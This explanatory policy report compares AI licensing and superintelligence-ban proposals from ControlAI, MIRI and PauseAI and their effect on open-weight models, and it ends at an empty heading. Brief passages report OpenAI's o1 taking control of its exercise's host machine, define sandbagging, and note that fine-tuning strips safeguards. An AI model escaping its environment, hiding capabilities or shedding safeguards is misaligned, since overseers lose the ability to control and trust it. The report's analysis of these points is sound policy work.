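# Licensing and prohibition plans for frontier AI from ControlAI, MIRI and pause advocates, and what they mean for open-weight models

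## Open weights, compute thresholds and the groups behind the plans

Between 2024 and 2026 several advocacy groups published detailed plans to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Some would require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a large model. Others would ban training runs above a fixed size, outlaw the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks), or stop progress towards it by treaty. The main plans come from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California; and PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands. All three groups believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

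Open-weight models are a particular difficulty for these plans because anyone can download and run them. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied.

### Weights and open release

An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is mostly a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain architecture (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Training adjusts these numbers by exposing the model to a great deal of data. The weights are the resulting values, and in policy discussions "weights" and "parameters" mean much the same thing. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Engineers don't write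 the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably work out from them why a model gave a particular answer.

A developer can offer a model to the public while keeping the weights on its own servers. Users then send requests through a chatbot or an API, the interface other programs use to reach the model. The developer can see these requests, refuse them, close accounts, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, each user runs a separate copy, and the developer has none of these controls over those copies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that such models are not fully open-source, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the code or training data. Many writers still call open-weight models "open-source".

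Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the result fell short of ChatGPT. People also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

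LLaMA also shows that weights can become public without the developer publishing them. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the leak as an example of proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, along with theft and imitation. Keeping weights on a server slows proliferation but doesn't stop it, because, according to the paper, other developers commonly match or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years. The most advanced models of 2023 also cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so far more people can afford to misuse one than to build one.

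Open release also has considerable benefits. Anderljung and colleagues call it an important public good because it lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study models they could not afford to train, which helps the public hold developers to account. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, credits these models with enabling breakthrough research but warns that nobody can recall them after release. Both the benefits and the risks have grown as the models have improved. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

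### Training compute and why regulators count it

Most of the plans need a way to tell dangerous training runs from harmless ones before the model is finished. They usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of those operations that hardware performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

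For language models there is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service that has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper. For each token, the model makes a forward pass to process it, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four. This adds up to about six operations per parameter for each token.

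For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach. One hundred Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, would finish this run in three million seconds, or roughly five weeks.

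The formula is rough, but its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count towards N.

Regulators like training compute as a measure mainly because developers can estimate it before starting a run. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the estimate without learning trade secrets. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Regulators are ultimately concerned with capability, and compute has some connection to it. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring greater capability.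 The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Training compute is still only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so the models that can be trained just under a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically takes only about 1% of the compute of the original run. Anyone who holds a model's weights can attempt such improvements. Erben and colleagues add that the link between training compute and capability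 has weakened since developers began building models that do more of their computation while answering a question.

For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and closer tests should then determine what the developer has to do. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them once they prove unnecessary. An outright ban above a threshold relies much more heavily on the compute figure, because nobody examines the individual model before the law forbids it.

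### The pause letter and the case for licensing

Two documents from 2023 set out the ideas that the later plans develop. The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatories by the institute's count, but no laboratory paused. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the pause working on shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders. They also asked for new regulators and for the tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter's only request related to open release was for systems to trace leaked models.

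In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues published an academic case for licensing. The paper had 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread. Penalties would come too late to prevent the resulting harm, so a government may need to require permission in advance. They considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. On open weights, they suggested it might be prudent to hold back dangerous models until developers could show that deployment was safe, much as researchers keep a newly discovered software flaw quiet until the affected company has a fix ready.

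### Four kinds of rule

**Licensing** makes an activity unlawful unless a regulator has approved it beforehand. The requirement can apply to release, much as a company may not sell a drug until the drug has passed its trials. It can also apply to development. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights. A licensing system assumes that a developer can meet the conditions and that a regulator can tell whether the developer has met them. Scher and colleagues, who write for MIRI, reject licensing, arguing that nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

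**A ban above a threshold** sets a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed, however careful they are, so the regulator doesn't judge individual cases. Developers can work out in advance whether a planned run is lawful, but any weakness of compute as a measure is also a weakness of the ban.

**A ban on an outcome** forbids a kind of system, in practice superintelligence, however much compute was used to build it. Developers therefore could not avoid the ban by using more efficient algorithms. But a developer may not know what a training run will produce until the system exists, so drafters add controls that apply earlier. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would also monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is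 operating. The effect of each text depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, and the definitions differ.

**A halt by treaty** is an agreement between states to stop the training and research that advance general AI capabilities, while existing systems stay in use. It can include a compute threshold as one of its articles. A treaty addresses the worry that a country that stopped alone would lose the lead to the next one. It also requires inspection, because rivals will not trust one another to comply. MIRI's proposed international agreement to halt AI development is a full draft of such a treaty.

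Most of the plans combine two or more of these rules, which affect open weights at different stages. A licence for release covers publication directly. A ban on large training runs or on superintelligence prevents certain weights from being created, but does not in itself stop anyone from publishing a smaller model. None of the four rules can recall weights that are already public.

### ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI

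Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and runs it. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the group's first campaign, which opposed the "responsible scaling policies" under which AI companies set their own conditions for building more powerful models. The group holds that building superintelligence would put humanity at risk of extinction, and it takes that message to legislators and the public. By its own count, it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians since November 2024. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* sets out its strategy, which is to win national laws against superintelligence first and then an international agreement to enforce them. It also criticises groups that only test models for danger, on the ground that a worrying result does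 not oblige anyone to act.

MIRI is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on that technical problem, now known as alignment. MIRI now says that those efforts failed, that extinction is the default outcome, and that AI development should stop altogether until somebody solves alignment. Lisa Thiergart founded its Technical Governance Team in February 2024. The team writes for governments and policy researchers, and much of its work is about how states could verify an agreement to stop.

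PauseAI started in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold over what he saw as an existential risk. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the movement wants to pause frontier development until its builders can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. It works through volunteers, street protests and national chapters, and some chapters, such as PauseAI US, run their own campaigns. Of the three groups, it relies most on public pressure, and its demands are closest to those of the 2023 letter.

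### The main documents by date

- 22 March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Future of Life Institute
- July 2023: *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, Miotti for ControlAI
- 9 October 2024: *PauseAI Proposal*, in the version cited here, PauseAI (2024)
- March 2025: *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI
- May 2025: *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team
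- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team
- May 2026: *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI
- 3 September 2026: *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar

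## ControlAI's licensing plan of 2024 and 2025

ControlAI's licensing plan grew out of a stricter proposal. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who then also worked at the AI company Conjecture, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would have banned every training run above 10^24 FLOP. By 2025 ControlAI was asking national governments to license runs above 10^25 FLOP, a limit ten times higher, and to ban four dangerous capabilities. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, links the two proposals.

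### The 2023 treaty for a global compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two limits on training compute. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit anyone, including armed forces, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems. Above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as information security and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. It would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it.

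The draft doesn't mention open weights, but its ban on transfer, possession and use would cover them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 38 times the compute set as the moratorium threshold, so publishing it would be an unlawful transfer and keeping a downloaded copy would be unlawful possession. A 10-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP would fall below the moratorium threshold but far above the danger threshold, so on a literal reading a hobbyist running it at home would have to demonstrate safeguards. Miotti's emergency measures, by contrast, suit only models that stay on a company's servers. His example of stopping a dangerous model from spreading is withdrawing API access.

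A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), gave the reasons for the cap. It described 10^24 FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT and argued that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. It also pointed out that GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, that several leading developers expected human-level AI within a few years, and that better algorithms were making the same amount of compute more dangerous. These are reasons for stopping soon, but they don't show that the danger begins at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti left the final figure to a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would also be the only organisation allowed to train models above the cap.

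Companies working between the two thresholds would have to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe. Miotti contrasted this with the AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", which in his view let development continue until somebody proved it dangerous. He conceded that AI experts did not know how to supply such proof. As one example, he suggested evidence that bypassing a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. An open-weight developer would struggle to meet that test because people can cheaply remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

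Miotti wanted one major country to impose a national cap first and build a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. Officials would rehearse using it every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Most of the major AI powers were then supposed to sign the treaty within a year of the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but none did.

### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence well enough to build powerful AI that remains under human control.

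Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, recorded soon after the plan's publication. He called the number a "forcing function" because it made the drafters ask whether their measures would hold for that long. The plan expects superintelligence within three to 15 years without intervention. Miotti thought a shorter period too risky because governments build institutions slowly, though he allowed that the work might take less time. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and he expected it to transform education and work even without superintelligence.

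*Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), a post on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2, lists the main headings of Phase 0. They include bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed, a rule that developers may deploy only systems with a valid safety justification, and licences for training, compute and applications. Wood thought the list was as good a starting point as any he had seen, but warned that changes outside it could also produce dangerous capabilities, because scientists still don't understand well how new abilities emerge.

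Limiting proliferation is the first condition of Phase 1. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that each additional person or country with access to a dangerous system adds to the risk and strains any agreement, since a state that restrains itself will resent others racing ahead. The host, Gus Docker, asked whether this would limit open-source AI. Miotti replied that "open weights" was the better term and that, past a certain level of capability, the world could not let such systems spread without governance, because a world of eight billion people includes terrorists and rogue states. He didn't specify that level in terms of compute or capabilities.

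Docker also objected that international control over what anybody may develop sounds authoritarian. Miotti answered that people already accept a ban on building nuclear weapons in their backyards. He also argued that open release would eventually bring more surveillance. If dangerous models were in every home, governments could prevent disaster only by watching every home, whereas today they could watch a small number of large data centres without intruding on everyone else's privacy. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it offers little help with models that are already public. Miotti compares computing hardware to uranium because it is scarce and physical, but model weights are neither scarce nor physical.

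The plan's international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that each country enforced its licensing rules. Permanent members of its executive board would have a veto. At a webinar that Wood chaired in November 2024, an audience member objected that a veto had caused the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy to fail. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a panellist, replied afterwards that states could agree much sooner on a treaty that kept vetoes, and could negotiate a stronger one later.

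A joint laboratory called GUARD would carry out the most advanced research under tight security and share the benefits with member states. Miotti accepted that even controllable AI could help somebody design a pathogen, so GUARD would share some of its results only with member governments.

### The national briefs of 2025

With its Direct Institutional Plan of March 2025, ControlAI began presenting the principles of *A Narrow Path* to national legislators. It wrote a short policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, in several versions. The American version would make the US AI Safety Institute an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, run by a bipartisan panel of commissioners and possibly funded by fees from the companies it regulates. The British version would give similar powers to the UK's AI Security Institute under the Department for Science, Innovation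 and Technology. A third version is for use in any country.

ControlAI made almost the same proposal to the White House on 14 March 2025. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) adds that the United States should then negotiate a deal under which other countries, including China, would adopt American standards and help pay for them.

The American, British and general briefs do not mention open weights, open source or the publication of a model, and neither does the White House submission. The consequences for open release therefore depend on how a regulator would read three licences and four prohibitions that ControlAI wrote in general terms.

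### The training licence

A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The applicant would submit a detailed risk management plan, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed unacceptable risks. In its British and general briefs, ControlAI also wants these plans to match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

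ControlAI mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" as well as compute, but it doesn't specify one for the licence. Miotti described one on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Testers would give an AI system the same tasks as human remote workers, and if it outperformed the workers, the regulator would treat it as having crossed the compute threshold. The purpose was to catch models that become more capable through better algorithms without a larger training run.

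Meta would have needed a licence to train Llama 3.1 405B, and its application would have had to explain how the company could shut the model down. A regulator might ask only about the training run and Meta's own servers, and Meta could then still publish the weights. If the regulator asked about every copy in use, no open-weight developer could comply, and the licence would in practice ban the open release of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The stricter reading fits better with ControlAI's stated aim of keeping models safe "before, during, and after development". The briefs leave the question open, though a developer deciding whether to invest in an open model would want the law to settle it.

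ControlAI's wording, which covers developers who train models "that exceed" the threshold, also leaves unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model must count the operations in the original training run. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B with 1% of its original compute would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the regulator counted only these new operations, hardly any fine-tuner would need a training licence. If it added them to the original run, everyone who fine-tuned this model would need one, including a student who trained it for an afternoon.

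### The compute licence

Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate more than 10^17 FLOP/s of capacity. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, much as banks verify theirs. The threshold is about the capacity of 100 Nvidia H100s at the precision common in AI training. The briefs don't specify a precision, which matters for enforcement because the same chip performs low-precision operations much faster than high-precision ones.

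The two thresholds fit together. At the limit of unlicensed capacity, a training run that required a licence would take

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years.

That assumes the chips work at peak speed throughout. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the run would take about eight years. Miotti described a similar effect on the Future of Life Institute Podcast when he proposed a hard cap on data centre size. He borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break the rules.

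Ten unlicensed data centres working together could finish the same run in less than four months at peak speed, or in nine to ten months at 40% of that speed. When Docker asked about such distributed training, Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make it inefficient, and that countries would have to monitor for evasion and punish it. He thus conceded that the size limit alone wouldn't stop a determined group with enough sites.

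The compute licence adds few restrictions for a developer that publishes a large open model. The developer would train in a licensed data centre whose operator knew its identity, and the licence does not cover what happens to the weights afterwards.

ControlAI's licensing plan would also miss most people who download open-weight models. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute takes 10^23 FLOP. One hundred H100s could do that in about 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% of peak. A data centre too small to need a licence could therefore modify a model in a month that it would need years to train. Large cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rent chips for fine-tuning, but ControlAI doesn't ask them to find out which model a customer is modifying. The licence wouldn't cover someone running the model on a private machine.

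### The application licence

The third licence is for developers who build applications on a licensed model. ControlAI's American version would require them to declare each purpose and sector they intend to use the model for, to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval only for a narrow use. The licence would also cover modifications, particularly those that make a model more capable. An application substantially similar to one already licensed would be approved automatically if it brought no significant gain in capability, though the developer might still need permission from the sector's regulator.

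The application licence is the one most likely to affect someone who downloads a model. Anyone who turned an open-weight model into a medical chatbot would have to declare its purpose and sector and report any significant modification. A company running a closed model could ask to see a licence before granting access, but the publisher of an open model has no way to check, so the regulator would have to find unlicensed users itself. The publisher might not need an application licence, since putting weights on a website does not clearly count as developing an application. It is also unclear whether a private person who only chats with a downloaded copy is developing one.

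A regulator that checked only for gains in capability could also automatically approve "uncensored" models, which often differ from the originals only in that they no longer refuse dangerous requests. ControlAI says modified models must remain "compliant with safety regulations", which gives the regulator grounds to reject them, but the rule for automatic approval would need to mention safeguards as well as capability.

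The application licence also depends on the training licence, because it applies to those who use "a licensed model". A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not need a licence, so on a literal reading its users wouldn't need one either. By the usual formula for training compute, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on nearly 24 trillion tokens and stay below 10^25 FLOP. Anyone could publish, download and modify that model without a licence, subject only to the prohibitions.

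### Four prohibited capabilities

ControlAI would ban four things whatever the size of the model:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- "Unbounded" AI, meaning a system for which nobody can make a robust case that it won't use dangerous capabilities.
- AI that can escape its designated environment, or that has access to outside systems and networks to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even if somebody authorised the access.
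- AI that improves or develops other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly.

The American brief accidentally reverses the rule on unbounded AI by forbidding systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". The White House submission has the intended wording.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti compared the rule on unbounded AI to the engineering of bridges and power stations, whose builders calculate in advance how much strain the structure will bear. Narrow systems can often satisfy the rule. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, only predicts protein structures. The developer of a general system might also satisfy it by showing, for instance, that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model could not discuss it. This evidence would be weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone could download the weights and fine-tune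 the model on chemistry data. A safety case for open weights would therefore have to account for fine-tuning by other people.

The rule on escape raises a different problem for open-weight models. Miotti's example was an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2024. Its o1 model, given a broken security exercise, gained control of the virtual machine hosting the exercise and started a new environment in which to solve it. The model got past one barrier but never left the server. OpenAI had designed the exercise's original environment and could repair it. Each user of an open-weight model chooses the environment, including whether to connect it to the internet, so the publisher has no single "designated" one to secure. If such a model reached a network it shouldn't, a regulator would have to decide whether to blame the publisher or the user.

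The ban on AI improving AI could affect ordinary work with open models. People often fine-tune an open model on text written by a stronger one, and the ban, read literally, would cover this because the stronger model is helping to develop the open one. Miotti intended something narrower. He wanted to prevent GPT-4 from considerably helping to build GPT-5, while still allowing people to use AI to transcribe a meeting or design a chip. He admitted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work, and said that courts and further discussion would have to settle the borderline cases. A hobbyist could hardly tell from the brief whether a given fine-tuning run would be banned.

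Under ControlAI's general brief, a developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal prosecution. A board of experts, called the AI Security Board in the American and British versions, would define the thresholds and capabilities that require a licence. It could also order the shutdown of any dangerous model or application, with advice from a group of scientists.

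These powers would work best against companies that run their own models. A person who fine-tunes a small open model has no licence to lose. The regulator could order that person to delete the file, or prosecute them, but only if it could identify them and they lived within its jurisdiction.

### The Apart Research red-teaming

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited participants to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T (2025) examined all six policies of Phase 0. He found that some definitions were vague, that the policies on AI capabilities were technically unsound, and that the plan made no provision for rare and extreme events. He also called the licensing framework inequitable and argued that states needed stronger incentives to sign the treaty. Another entry, on China, questioned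 whether regulators there could act independently.

The briefs partly support the charge of inequity. Most small developers would not need a training licence, because they can't afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the application licence has no size limit of its own, so a two-person company building on a licensed model would have to apply, as a large one would. If the regulator charged fees, as the American brief suggests it could, they would burden the small company more. Automatic approval would reduce the burden but not remove it.

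In a short published comment on Giftson T's entry, the sprint's reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out the missing incentives and the danger of "sandbagging", in which a model or its developer deliberately lowers the model's test results to hide what it can do. Sandbagging threatens the parts of the plan that rely on measured capability, such as the comparison with remote workers and the ban on superintelligence, but it would not affect a count of the operations in a training run.

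Miotti had already partly answered the complaint about incentives in the 2024 interview, when he said that countries that joined would share in the benefits of GUARD's research. But GUARD belongs to Phase 1, and the reviewer's complaint was about Phase 0, when states would have to accept the restrictions before the laboratory had produced anything to share.

Giftson T would start oversight earlier than the compute licence does, at the factories that make the chips. He would also suspend the development of general AI systems until researchers had better tools for analysing them. He wrote that even with these changes, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

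## ControlAI's 2026 bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Unlike ControlAI's 2025 briefs, the bill does not require a training licence or set a compute threshold in FLOP. A developer could be prosecuted for working towards a forbidden system or for carelessly risking creating one.

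The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026. The introduced version seems very close to it. In *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the May wording only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm's summary of the offences, the precursors and the duty to seek a treaty also matches the draft. ControlAI may have corrected smaller errors in the introduced version. One such error in the May draft is that the penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

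### What counts as superintelligence

The draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The wording leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four or only one. Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with people rather than with the state.

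A company can hardly know in advance how well the intelligence services would cope with its model. The definition is also broader than the danger Sobel described to the Commons, which was an entity that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. The draft requires none of these abilities, and the system doesn't have to act on its own. A hacking tool used by criminals might qualify if it could disable police systems badly enough to endanger the country.

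### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft also controls three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence.

**Precursor resources** are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary, who would run the whole regime, must list compute as one and may add others.

**Precursor skills** are abilities that suggest an AI system is approaching superintelligence. The draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. A model that breaks into a network by itself would have the first skill even if a person supplied the server, but a model that helps a security engineer who chooses every step would not.

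**Precursor accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research as one, meaning research in which AI systems do much of the designing, training or testing of other AI systems. The draft covers this work only if the AI influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each major stage.

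That last condition makes the bill narrower than ControlAI's 2025 ban on AI that improves other AI, which on a literal reading covered ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by a stronger model. Under the bill, a laboratory that let a group of AI agents choose experiments and build the next model overnight would be doing automated AI research, but a hobbyist who chose the method and approved the run in advance would not.

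### Offences in place of a licence

A person commits the main offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Facilitation includes pursuing an accelerant or doing work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to hack without human help could therefore break the law long before anyone built a superintelligence. Good intentions, voluntary safety codes and the fact that the work was a by-product of other research are no defence to the intentional form of the offence.

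To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show a substantial risk that the activity could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer ignored this risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The court would presume that the substantial risk existed if the work was "materially connected" with a material improvement in a precursor skill.

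Developers would also have to follow precautions that the Home Secretary sets in regulations. These would have to include filtering training data and ensuring that training, including fine-tuning, does not reward precursor skills. Breaking the rules would be an offence in itself, and a breach connected with the risk would be enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and intentionally pursuing an accelerant, would be separate offences. The most serious offences would carry up to life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

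Unlike a licence requirement set at 10^25 FLOP, these offences would not go out of date as algorithms improve, but they would leave developers less certain of what is legal. A "material" improvement is whatever an expert evaluator would consider a meaningful increase. The Home Secretary could publish tests and thresholds as evidence of such an increase, but they would not be conclusive. The precautions would become law without a vote unless Parliament objected, although the Home Secretary would first have to publish the reasoning behind them.

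### The compute register and emergency powers

The Home Secretary would place the most important compute providers on a public register. Registered providers would have to record their customers' identities, how much compute each customer uses and, if known, what for. Every provider, registered or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its chips to commit an offence. These duties resemble the customer checks in the 2025 compute licence, but a data centre would not need permission to operate.

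Inspectors could enter business premises and demand access to an AI system. They could test it without letting the developer watch, so that the developer could not train a model to pass. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law in a way that could contribute to superintelligence, a suspension notice could stop the work. An emergency direction could apply even to a developer or operator that had broken no rule, if a precursor skill in its system was approaching a level that endangered national security. It would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it.

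### Publishing weights in Britain

The draft mentions weights only in its list of things a court must confiscate after a conviction for one of the most serious offences. The court would order the weights and "any copy, derivative, or backup" destroyed unless investigators needed them. That could work for a model that never left a company's servers, but a British court would have no power over downloaded copies held abroad.

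The draft doesn't make publishing weights an offence. Uploading a superintelligent model might count as "deploying" it, but the draft doesn't define the word. For less capable models, the bill mainly covers making AI more capable and barely covers giving more people access to an existing capability. Publishing a finished model doesn't make it better at hacking, for example. A British developer who followed the precautions during training could therefore lawfully publish the weights in most cases.

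The clearest exception is a model built to carry out AI research by itself. The definition of automated AI research covers the goal of "enabling" AI systems to do such work, and anyone who published a model for that purpose would enable it on every computer that could run the model. The publisher could be guilty even if it hoped the research would cure diseases.

Recklessness is harder to judge. Suppose a British company publishes a general-purpose model and a stranger fine-tunes it so that it can break into networks on its own. The stranger made the improvement, but a prosecutor could argue that the publication was "materially connected" with it. If the court agreed, it would presume a substantial risk. The case would then depend on the company's conduct, and the court must consider whether the company ignored warnings or test results. The company would be in a weak position if its own tests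 had shown that fine-tuning could cheaply add this skill and it published anyway. If it had run no such tests, it could hardly claim to have given the risk due consideration.

Individual employees and volunteers could also be liable. The draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that "contribute to" someone else's offence as having committed it. To escape conviction, they would have to show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. A volunteer who helped release a model could find the last condition hard to meet, because nobody can supervise what strangers do with a downloaded file.

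A Home Secretary might also be able to use the precautions to restrict open release without a new Act. The precautions are meant to avoid material improvements in precursor skills, and outsiders can cause such improvements by fine-tuning a model, so the Home Secretary could argue that some developers must keep their weights private. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. A rule against all open-weight releases would therefore be hard to defend, but one covering only models with strong hacking abilities might survive a challenge.

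The enforcement powers would be weakest against people who run models at home, because inspectors could not enter a private dwelling. An emergency direction would also be hard to apply to a website that only hosted the model file, because the website would have neither developed nor operated the model.

### Weights published abroad

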